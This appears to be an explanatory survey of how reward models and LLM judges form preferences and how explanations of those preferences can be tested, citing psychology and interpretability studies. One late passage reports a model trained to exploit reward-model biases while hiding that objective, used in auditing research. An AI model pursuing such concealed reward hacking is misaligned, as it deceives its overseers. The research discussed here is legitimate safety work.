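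A general preference model needs a different training method because there is no score to maximise. In Google DeepMind's Nash learning from human feedback, two language models play a game in which each is trained to write responses that the preference model favours over the other's. At the equilibrium, neither can improve by changing how it responds. If one response beats every other, both players always give it. Liu and colleagues prove that the players vary their responses exactly when no such response exists. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, both players give each response a third of the time. Maximising a reward score, without a penalty for departing from the original model, would instead settle on whichever response scored highest.

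Even scoring responses separately can produce cycles if each score is a range of possibilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used a judge's probabilities for each score from 1 to 9 and compared ways of turning them into a preference. One method asks how likely a score drawn for one response is to exceed a score drawn for the other. Suppose the judge gives equal probability to three scores for each response:

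| Response | Possible scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A outscores B in five of the nine combinations, B outscores C in five, and C outscores A in five. If their average scores were compared instead, all three pairs would tie. Reducing the judge's uncertainty to one number per response can therefore remove a cycle, even when the judge never sees two responses together.

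### How much the single score loses

Defenders of scalar reward models usually argue that these losses are small in practice, and several of the results support this. Scores account for nearly all the predictable pattern in the Arena votes. In the experiments by Wang, Zhang and Choi, the method that can represent cycles was no more accurate than comparing averages. With GPT-4o as the judge, it matched human preferences in 87.8% of pairs on RewardBench, compared with 88.0% for averages. Xu and colleagues found that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to a full set of comparisons between language models brought the ranking closer to human votes than comparing every model with one fixed opponent, raising the correlation from 0.950 to 0.964. A single scale can therefore work well for averaging out a judge's inconsistencies.

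RewardBench tests pairs separately, so it can show whether being able to represent cycles improves ordinary predictions, but not whether a method handles cycles correctly. The defence also concerns averages. In Xing's example of a reversed ranking, the cyclic share was 31%, compared with 4.2% in the Arena votes. A small cyclic part will rarely reverse a clear preference, but it can reverse a close one, and language models late in training often produce responses with close scores.

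Small score gaps need to be interpreted more carefully than large ones. If a reward model scores B 0.12 above A, a developer can ask annotators to compare the two directly, several times, before concluding that people prefer B. If the annotators choose A, the developer can then look for the other comparisons that raised B's score. If they split evenly, separating the votes by annotator may show whether everyone was indifferent or two groups had opposite preferences.

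## Whether attributes weigh the same in every comparison

The effect of one attribute on a response's score can depend on the response's other attributes, so an attribute may not weigh the same in every comparison. This can happen even when preferences fit a single scale without any cycles. When people or pairwise judges compare responses, the weights can also depend on the rival response and on how the comparison is posed. People often sum up a reward model's preferences in a phrase such as "it rewards brevity", which suggests that being shorter helps by about the same amount in every comparison. An analyst makes the same assumption by writing the score gap as a weighted sum of attribute differences, with one set of weights for every pair.

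### What each kind of model can show

Even in a scalar reward model, an attribute's weight can vary with the prompt and the rest of the response. Headings add 0.9 to the long egg answer but only 0.2 to the short one. The triple spaces that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy studied raise scores on some topics and lower them on others.

The rival response, however, cannot affect the weights. If A′ is an edited version of A, the edit changes the score gap by

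[r(x, A′) − r(x, B)] − [r(x, A) − r(x, B)] = r(x, A′) − r(x, A),

and B drops out. Removing A's headings costs it 0.9 points against any rival. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018), in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*, make the general point that ranking items by separate scores forces the order of any two items to be the same whatever else is available.

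A pairwise judge has no such restriction.

| An attribute's weight can depend on | Scalar reward model | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Yes | Yes |
| The rest of the same response | Yes | Yes |
| The rival response | No | Yes |
| The order of the responses | No | Yes |
| A third response | No | Only if the judge sees all three |

Human annotators can show all of these effects, and a scalar model trained on their labels has to average over them. Suppose annotators choose A over B 70% of the time when a third response is on the screen and 50% of the time when it isn't. If half the labels come from each situation, A wins 60% of the comparisons, which implies a score gap of 0.41. Taken separately, the two situations would imply gaps of 0.85 and zero. An explanation of the 0.41 gap could be right about the network without describing how annotators chose in either situation.

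### Similar responses and shared dimensions

Amos Tversky and Edward Russo argued in 1969 that similar items are easier to compare. A reader can ignore everything else when two answers differ only in their headings. If the answers also differ in wording, examples and tone, the reader has to weigh these differences against one another and may overlook the headings.

One simple way to express this is to divide the difference in value by the dissimilarity of the responses to get the log-odds of choosing the better one. In this invented example, headings are worth 0.9 and the answers are otherwise equally good:

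| Pair | Difference in value | Dissimilarity | Log-odds | Better answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer with and without headings | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.80 | 86% |
| Different answers, one with headings | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 61% |

An analyst who assumed the Bradley–Terry model would estimate the weight of headings at 1.80 from the edited pair and 0.45 from the other pair. Choices between a response and its edited version may therefore exaggerate how much an attribute matters in ordinary pairs. This possible exaggeration is relevant to studies such as the one by Bharadwaj and colleagues, which asked people to compare rewritten responses, but it does not affect a scalar reward model's scores.

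An attribute's weight also depends on whether both options have a score on it. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, asked people to compare pairs of students by their likely college grades. Both students had a score on one shared dimension, such as English skills, and each also had a score on a dimension that the other lacked. People gave more weight to the shared dimension, and warning them against this did not reduce the effect.

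Psychologists call a difference between two items alignable if both have a value on the same dimension, and nonalignable if only one does. Lindemann and Markman (1996), in *Alignability and Attribute Importance in Choice*, tested whether people favour alignable differences even when the nonalignable ones are important. Participants chose between pairs of fictitious colleges. Each statement about a college, such as one about its housing, had a counterpart for the other college in only some of the pairs where it appeared. The table shows the average number of differences of each kind that participants mentioned, either when justifying their choices in writing or when thinking aloud.

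| Task and topics | Alignable | Nonalignable |
|---|---|---|
| Written, more important topics | 1.72 | 0.91 |
| Written, less important topics | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| Aloud, more important topics | 3.17 | 1.58 |
| Aloud, less important topics | 2.92 | 2.08 |

Less important topics that both descriptions covered were mentioned more often than important topics that only one covered. Lindemann and Markman note that Markman and Medin had found a similar preference in 1995 for alignable differences. The college study counted what people mentioned, though, and the reasons people state can differ from what determines their choice. *Comparison and choice*, a 1995 review by Medin, Goldstone and Markman, lists "dynamic weighting of aspects" among the processes that choices share with judgements of similarity.

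This could affect how much an omission influences the labels. In Zhao's medical example, the missing caveat is a nonalignable difference. If the rejected answer had said that no precautions were necessary, the difference would be alignable, and annotators might give it more weight. The caveat is the same in both cases, so describing the result as "annotators reward caution" would leave out the effect of the rejected answer.

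### Judging side by side or one at a time

People's preferences can even reverse depending on whether they see the options together or separately. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of about $24 if it was the smaller one and $20 if it was the larger, although chance could explain that difference (p = 0.1). Students who saw both offered significantly more for the larger one, and the reversal between formats was highly significant.

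Hsee explains this by how easily people can evaluate each attribute on its own. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know that a torn cover is a defect. When they see both dictionaries, they can compare the numbers of entries, so they give that attribute more weight.

An experiment on CD players tested this explanation by changing what people knew. One player had less distortion but held only five discs, while the other held 20. Some of the 202 students also learned the range of distortion found in most players. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices they offered:

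| Format | Range of distortion | Low-distortion player | 20-disc player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | Not given | $228 | $204 |
| Separately | Not given | $212 | $256 |
| Together | Given | $222 | $186 |
| Separately | Given | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared once people knew the range. This supports the explanation, because the players and the question were the same in every condition.

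Neither judging options separately nor judging them together is always right. Hsee (1998) found that people who judged sets of dishes separately valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set is better for anyone willing to throw the broken pieces away, and people preferred it when they saw both. Other cases have no obvious answer. Hsee and colleagues describe a study of how people would settle a dispute with a neighbour. When people saw two settlements together, 75% preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When people rated the settlements separately, 71% found the equal split more acceptable. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that such reversals do not show which way of evaluating is reliable.

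Annotators usually compare responses side by side, but someone using a chatbot often reads only one answer. The labels may therefore give extra weight to differences that a user would never notice. A scalar reward model trained on those labels can apply the same weights when it scores a single response. Unlike the students, it has also been trained on many responses and may have learned what counts as unusually long or detailed.

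### How the format changes a language model's judgement

Language-model judges can work in either format. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether the format affects how much irrelevant attributes matter. They recorded four judges' preferences between pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote each losing response to be more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. The table shows how often the rewrite reversed the judge's preference, averaged over the three attributes. It also shows how often the judges declared a tie in a separate test where both responses followed all the formatting instructions.

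| Judge | Reversed, separate scores | Reversed, pairwise | Ties, separate scores | Ties, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Pairwise preferences reversed in about 35% of cases, while separate scores reversed in about 9%. These rates were nearly the same for all three attributes. The rewriter may also have changed other things, but both formats used the same rewrites, so those changes alone cannot explain the gap.

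A low reversal rate could mean that separate scores are insensitive, because a judge that gave every response the same score would never reverse a preference. Tripathi and colleagues partly answer this objection with an experiment in which a program could check whether responses followed three formatting instructions, so the better response was known. Pairwise comparison and separate scoring both usually identified it when the worse response was unaltered. When the worse response was made more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that response broke only one or two of the instructions. Accuracy with separate scores barely changed.

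Jeong and colleagues had found a similar weakness in 2024, but they also found evidence in favour of pairwise judging. The table compares the formats on adversarial pairs from LLMBar, where the worse response looks better, and on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench.

| Judge | Adversarial, separate | Adversarial, pairwise | Ordinary, separate | Ordinary, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
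| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Every judge did better on the adversarial pairs when it scored each response separately, and better on the ordinary pairs when it compared the two responses directly. Jeong and colleagues suggest that seeing both responses gives a judge useful context but also makes it more likely to rely on superficial differences. The visible differences in an ordinary pair often reflect quality, whereas adversarial pairs are designed so that these differences mislead the judge.

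Part of the contrast may come from how the team calculated the separate scores. On the adversarial pairs, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, which gives fine distinctions. On MT-Bench, they used the judge's stated score directly, which probably produced more ties. But pairwise judging also did better in the *MENLO* experiments, where the separate graders had a detailed rubric, so the advantage on ordinary pairs is probably real.

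Having judges write about each response separately before comparing the two keeps some of the advantages of both methods. Jeong and colleagues found that this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 48.6% to 70.8%. On ordinary pairs, the effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a loss of 3.1 points for GPT-4o mini.

### Close pairs and presentation order

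A judge forced to choose between two responses can also pick a winner when they are nearly equal in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini repeat the same comparisons 50 times on 29 tasks. Each judge also scored every response separately 50 times. The responses were deliberately close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same task. Most tasks were more stable, with median rates of 4% and 6% for the two judges, but each judge's rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 tasks. The average gap between separate scores was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

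Yagubyan concludes that a pairwise win does not necessarily show a real difference in quality. The small score gaps could also reflect the scoring scale, since scores above 9 leave little room to distinguish two good answers. Either way, someone explaining a single verdict on such a pair might be explaining random variation in sampling. In these data, the majority verdict needed 11 repetitions on average to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability.

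Presentation order is harder to assess from this experiment. Response A, which Yagubyan describes as the one presented first, won the majority on 72% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 59% with GPT-4.1-mini. Only the 72% differs significantly from an even split. But the order was random in each trial. If "A" means whichever response came first, a judge that consistently preferred one text would pick A only about half the time and would wrongly appear unstable. If "A" means a fixed text, its wins may reflect quality instead of position. Xu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so their results are clearer evidence that order matters.

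Averaging over both orders is the usual remedy for position bias, but it can hide a change in an attribute's weight. Suppose a judge compares an answer with headings to the same answer without them. The log-odds of choosing the version with headings are 1.5 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so the average is 1.0. Headings might always be worth 1.0, with a bonus of 0.5 for whichever response comes first. Or there might be no bonus, and headings might be worth 1.5 in the first response and 0.5 in the second. Comparing two equally good answers without headings would help distinguish these cases, because the judge would favour the first answer only if there were a general bonus.

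### Adding a third response

A third option can change the choice between two others even if almost nobody picks it. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, showed this with 153 business students who chose between products in six categories. One set of beers was:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
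| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The decoy is cheaper than the competitor, but it costs the same as the target and is worse, so there is no reason to choose it over the target. Students chose decoys only 2% of the time, but adding one raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points across groups of students. The gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for televisions. Among 93 students who chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the gain was only 3 points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier choices.

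This violates regularity, the condition that adding an option cannot make an existing one more popular. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to several options satisfies regularity, so it cannot reproduce the effect. One explanation is that the decoy widens the range of quality and makes the competitor's 20-point advantage look smaller. But Huber and colleagues found that widening the range further did not increase the effect, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

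A model can represent such effects if each item's score depends on the other items present. In an example from Pfannschmidt and colleagues, an item's score is the average support it gets from the others. Item a gets 0.7 from b, 0.5 from c and 0.1 from d. Item b gets 0.2 from a, 0.8 from c and 0.9 from d. When c is the third item, a scores 0.6 and b scores 0.5. Replacing c with d changes the scores to 0.4 for a and 0.55 for b, so b now ranks above a.

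Early evidence from language models was mixed. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured how much adding a decoy changed how often models chose a target product, such as a phone or a car. It tested seven models, each with a cheaper and a more expensive target. In nine of the 14 cases the decoy lowered the target's share of choices, the opposite of its effect on people. With Flan-T5, the decoy raised the target's share by 20 points when the target was the cheaper product and lowered it by 18 when it was the more expensive one. The extra option may simply have made that model favour cheaper products.

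Tripathi and colleagues ran a test closer to reward modelling. Two Llama 3 judges ranked responses A, B and C, and then A, B and D. Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 10.5% of cases for the smaller judge and 7.1% for the larger one. When C or D was listed first, the rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. C and D were not designed as decoys, so the test shows that rankings depend on the set of responses, but not which attributes gain weight. Some reversals may also reflect general instability in the judges' rankings, which a test with reworded instructions could estimate.

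This matters for preference data because developers sometimes ask for a ranking of several responses and then split it into pairs. The record of A beating B then no longer shows which other responses could have influenced the choice.

### Stating the format and the range

"It rewards brevity" is therefore incomplete as an explanation. It needs to include how the responses were compared and which pairs the claim covers. These invented examples show what that might look like:

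| What the claim explains | A more complete claim |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | On how-to prompts, cutting 300-word answers to 150 words raises the score by 0.4 on average |
| Pairwise judge | Reading both answers, in both orders, the judge picks the shorter in 65% of how-to pairs where one is twice as long |
| Preference labels | Annotators who saw two how-to answers together chose the shorter in 58% of pairs where one was twice as long |

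The claim about the scalar model doesn't need to specify the other response, because the score changes by the same amount whatever that response is. The claims about the judge and the annotators do need to specify it, and neither implies the other, even if the judge was trained on those annotators' labels.

An explanation that starts with many conditions can still become broad enough to be useful if the effect is stable. A developer can test the same edit against short and long competing responses, in both orders, and drop a condition from the claim if it makes little difference. If brevity helps against long responses but hurts against short ones, "the model rewards brevity" is wrong for some of the pairs it seems to cover, and the developer needs to report the two effects separately.

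## Testing whether an explanation is right

An explanation can state its format and range exactly and still name the wrong attribute. Suppose one researcher thinks the reward model prefers the long egg answer because of its headings, and another thinks it's because of its length. They could use each explanation to predict preferences on new pairs of responses, or edit the named attribute and score the result. They could also plant a known bias in a model to see whether their methods find it, or change the model and check that only the named preference changes.

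### Predicting new preferences

The easiest way to test an explanation is to predict which response the model will prefer in new pairs, because this requires only the pairs and the model's scores for them. An explanation that predicts badly is wrong or leaves out a lot, but even one that predicts well may be wrong, because an attribute that occurs alongside the true cause predicts almost as well as the cause itself.

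Of the 100 egg answers used earlier, 40 are long with headings, 40 are short without headings, 10 are long without headings, and 10 are short with headings. A different reward model might give every long answer 2.4 and every short answer 1.1. Headings have no effect on these scores, but if a researcher compares each answer that has headings with each one that lacks them, and sets aside ties, the answer with headings wins 94% of the time. "It prefers headings" therefore looks like an excellent explanation, but it is wrong on all of the few pairs where the shorter answer has the headings.

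Sodhi and colleagues tested their written criteria by using them to predict which response would be preferred. One set of criteria favors concrete deliverables, such as code or lists, even when they contain minor inaccuracies. But the reward model may be responding either to the deliverables themselves or to something that accompanies them, such as a confident tone. Accurate predictions on ordinary pairs of responses can't show which of these it responds to.

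Freedman and Toni (2026) show in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* that it can be possible to predict a choice well without identifying its cause. They had language models choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. A logistic regression fitted to the choices on 400 problems predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new ones. For each new problem, they compared the attribute that contributed most to the regression's prediction with the one the language model named as most important. The two matched 61.0% of the time. For GPT-5-nano choosing software without extended reasoning, the regression predicted 86.5% of choices, but the attributes matched only 36.8% of the time.

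With four attributes, the chance rate is higher than 25%. If all combinations of ratings were equally likely, a model that randomly named one of the attributes on which its chosen option was better would match the regression about half the time. The regression is also not known to be correct, and Freedman and Toni present it as a reconstruction.

Models that make the same predictions can rely on different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a 2026 paper, compared such models on 20 datasets. Among pairs of models that agreed on a prediction, 76.8% differed in at least one of their three most important features, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. On census data, a person's sex was among the top three features for a logistic regression but not for a model built from decision trees. A simple model that reproduces a reward model's preferences may likewise rely on different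 features than the reward model does.

### Editing the named attribute

Editing answer A can show which of the two explanations of the egg answers is right. In the model that scores only length, removing A's headings leaves A's score at 2.4, while shortening A lowers it to 1.1. An edit may change other things too, but this test is still harder to pass than a test of prediction. Most of the mechanisms that He and colleagues' trained explainer named pointed to the response the reward model preferred, but fewer than half passed both edit tests.

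*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that predicting the result of an edit from an attribution can be no better than guessing. Analysts often rely on such predictions instead of making the edit. They assume that an attribute with a large positive share must raise the score and that one with a share of zero can't matter.

### The impossibility result

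The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it gives to features add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, which may be one reference text or a distribution. A method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

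Bilodeau and colleagues also make two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its present value and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user cares about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

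An invented example with one feature shows the problem. Response A has 300 words, the reference text has 100, and nothing else differs. Three networks agree on both texts but not on a slightly longer version of A:

| Network | 100 words | 300 words | 310 words | Credit for length | Effect of ten more words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 | +0.1 |
| Second | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0 |
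| Third | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 | −0.1 |

Every complete method must give length a credit of 1.3 in all three networks. This credit depends on how the score compares with a distant text's score, so it doesn't show the effect of a small change to A.

The general proof works in the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any credit whatever, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. Now suppose a user wants to decide from the credit alone whether more of a feature raises or lowers the output. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models where it raises the output, that the user concludes this. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of the opposite conclusion over all models where it lowers the output. Then

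specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule for reading the credits is guaranteed to beat it.

The theorem concerns features that vary continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof works for discrete features with more than a few values. It doesn't cover attributes that are either present or absent, such as headings, but their Shapley shares can mislead in the same way. Suppose headings add 0.9 to the score of the long egg answer, as before, but subtract 0.9 from the score of the short one. Their Shapley share with B as the reference is ½ × (−0.9) + ½ × 0.9 = 0. An analyst might conclude that headings don't matter, although removing them from A would lower its score by 0.9.

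The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the credits to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature, then checked these judgments by running the networks on altered inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Simpler methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. None of the datasets involved language, and the image features were single pixels, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about attributes like headings.

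The result does not apply to every inference. If a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, the usual methods recover its behaviour correctly. ArmoRM's final step is such a sum, so the shares of its heads show how changing a head's score would affect the output, but not how changing the text would. The gradient is also reliable for sufficiently small changes, which do not include removing a heading.

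The remaining option is to run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a user who tries enough of them will detect any effect above a chosen size, provided there is a limit to how fast the output can change. If each random alteration has a 20% chance of revealing the effect, ten of them will reveal it 89% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features that have to change together. They estimate about 20,000 runs for one case with ten features. For a single named attribute of a response, a few careful edits are enough to show whether changing it affects the reward, which the credit assigned to that attribute does not establish.

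The same gap appears when language models explain their own answers. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, a 2026 paper, studied models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. The features that some models scored as most important were not necessarily the ones whose change was enough to alter the answer. The two sets of features agreed more often for Claude 4.6.

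### When explanation methods disagree

Different attribution methods often produce different explanations of the same output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which methods that people treat as interchangeable produced feature rankings with median correlations below 0.5.

The two methods may be calculating different quantities, so such a disagreement doesn't show that either is faulty. The share credited to the egg answer's headings likewise changed with the reference text. *GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement as a difference caused by how a method fills in removed features or handles joint effects. In one of its examples, a feature's effect is simply added to the model's output, but methods still give the feature different credit because it is correlated with other features.

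When two explanation methods disagree, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking first that they explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, and then that they remove features in the same way. If they still disagree after those checks, that is evidence of a fault. For example, SHAP would be unstable if, with fixed settings, it ranked headings above length on one run and below it on the next.

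When a judge writes a critique before its verdict, credit for the verdict can go to words in the critique as well as words in the prompt. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes a "self-attribution fallacy", which is treating credit given to words the model has already generated as an answer to a question about the prompt. Suppose most of the credit for a verdict goes to the phrase "clearer headings" in the judge's critique. This may show that the verdict depended on the critique, but not that the judge wrote the phrase because of A's headings.

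### More than one internal explanation

Looking inside the network may not end these ambiguities, even though the network performs one definite calculation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one account of that calculation meets the usual standards for internal explanations, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to calculate this. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for the first input without the second, or the second without the first.

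The team first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each contained 85 perfect circuits. For each circuit, an average of 536 ways of assigning logical operations to the neurons fitted their activity.

The team then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the steps of each. To test a match, they changed the neurons' activity and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so these interventions did not reveal which algorithm the network used.

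The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. A network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These networks are tiny, and fewer rival accounts might fit a reward model because researchers can test it on endlessly many texts. For example, a text with line breaks but no headings can show whether the network detects headings or line breaks. It is harder to choose between accounts that agree about every text but place the calculation in different neurons or divide it into different steps. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

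When several explanations fit a reward model's scores, a developer who wants to predict or change those scores can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. But someone who claims to have found how the network compares two responses needs a reason to reject the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one.

### Recovering a planted bias

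Kantamneni and colleagues note that nobody has a true list of the concepts a language model uses, so an explanation can't be checked against one. Researchers can supply part of that list by planting a bias, then test whether an explanation method finds it.

Such experiments are rare for reward models. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy ran a direct one to check how much their automated search might miss. They chose three attributes that a program can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. They added a fixed bonus to a reward model's score whenever a response had the attribute, along with random noise to represent everything else that affects scores. Then they ran the first step of the search to see whether the language model would propose the planted attribute.

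The language model could still propose the rewarded attribute when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It may have been partly guessing, since headings and lists are commonly suspected of affecting reward, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals did not depend strictly on what separated high scores from low ones. The proposals were most successful when many responses had the attribute and many lacked it. Each condition had only ten trials, and the experiment left out the later steps of the search. The bonus was also outside the network, so this design cannot test methods that read internal features.

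The closest experiment with preferences trained into a network is in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary buyers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each buyer had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 choices per buyer but not the weights.

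| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights inferred from new choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Inferred weights and weights the model reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Inferred weights and reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Inferred weights and reports after training on reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row confirms that the planting worked, which any such test needs to check. The third row shows that the reports could not have come from common sense. For the last row, the team trained the models on the correct weights of half the buyers and tested them on the other half.

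The experiment suggests that a model's written reasons can be accurate, but its task was easier than explaining a judge's preference between two essays. Each option was a list of five attributes, which the prompt named, so the models had to report how much weight they gave each attribute but didn't have to discover which attributes mattered.

Other tests plant something in the model's input instead of in the model. Marioriyad and colleagues attached false dates to responses, for example, and Reber and colleagues added typos. *LIBERTy* (2026) generates its texts from an explicit causal model, so changing one attribute produces a properly matched text. It then scores explanation methods by how closely they estimate the resulting change in a model's output. Knowing how the texts were generated still leaves the model's reasons unknown.

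In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a language model trained to exploit the biases of reward models while concealing that aim. Four human teams had investigated an earlier version in a competition. Auditing such a model tests whether auditors can find its hidden objective, which is a different task from explaining a gap between a reward model's scores.

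A better test of a method for explaining reward models would be to train several copies of a model from the same starting point, planting a bias in some of them, and check whether the method finds it. The planted biases should include odd ones that no one would guess, such as a preference for answers that mention Tuesday. The copies without a planted bias would reveal false alarms. Success would show only that the method finds biases like the planted ones, which may be simpler than those a model learns from ordinary labels.

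### Changing the model

If an explanation is right, a researcher should be able to remove the named preference and leave the others alone. For the original egg model, removing the effect of headings should change the scores as follows:

| Text | Score before | Expected score after |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with headings (A) | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Long, no headings | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Short, with headings | 1.3 | 1.1 |
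| Short, no headings (B) | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The rows that should stay the same matter as much as the rows that should change. If the score for the long answer without headings also fell, to 1.2 for example, the change would have removed part of the effect of length too. The linear edits by Fein and colleagues failed this way for agreement with the user, because they also removed useful agreement.

This test can reject a correct explanation. If two parts of the network detect headings, disabling one may barely change the scores. The test can also accept a wrong explanation, because researchers can check only the preferences they think to measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that the bias may have moved to another feature.

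Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion from their written lists would produce better language models. They propose editing the criteria, training a language model against a judge that uses the edited version, and measuring whether the targeted behaviour changes without new problems appearing. This would test the explanation on a trained model's behaviour, which matters most to developers, but it would require a full training run for each criterion.

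### What each claim needs

The table lists claims about headings roughly from weakest to strongest, though a stronger claim does not always include the weaker ones. In the egg example, headings raise the score on average, but removing them from A would not reverse the preference.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Assumption it rests on | Egg example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings predict the choice | Accuracy on pairs that played no part in forming the explanation | Future pairs resemble the tested ones | The answer with headings scores higher in 96% of pairs drawn from the 100 answers |
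| Removing headings would change this choice | The model's score for an edited version of this response | The edit changes nothing else that matters | False, since A would still win by 0.4 |
| Headings change the score on average | Edits to a sample of responses chosen in advance, with a correction for rewriting errors | The remaining errors cancel out, and the sample represents the texts of interest | They add 0.55 on average |
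| The network computes whether there are headings | Internal changes that alter scores as predicted, and texts that rule out rivals such as line breaks | No rival internal account passes the same tests | The four scores cannot show this |
| Annotators wanted headings | Considered choices between responses that differ only in headings | The choices reflect what people value, not habit or inattention | The network's scores cannot show this |
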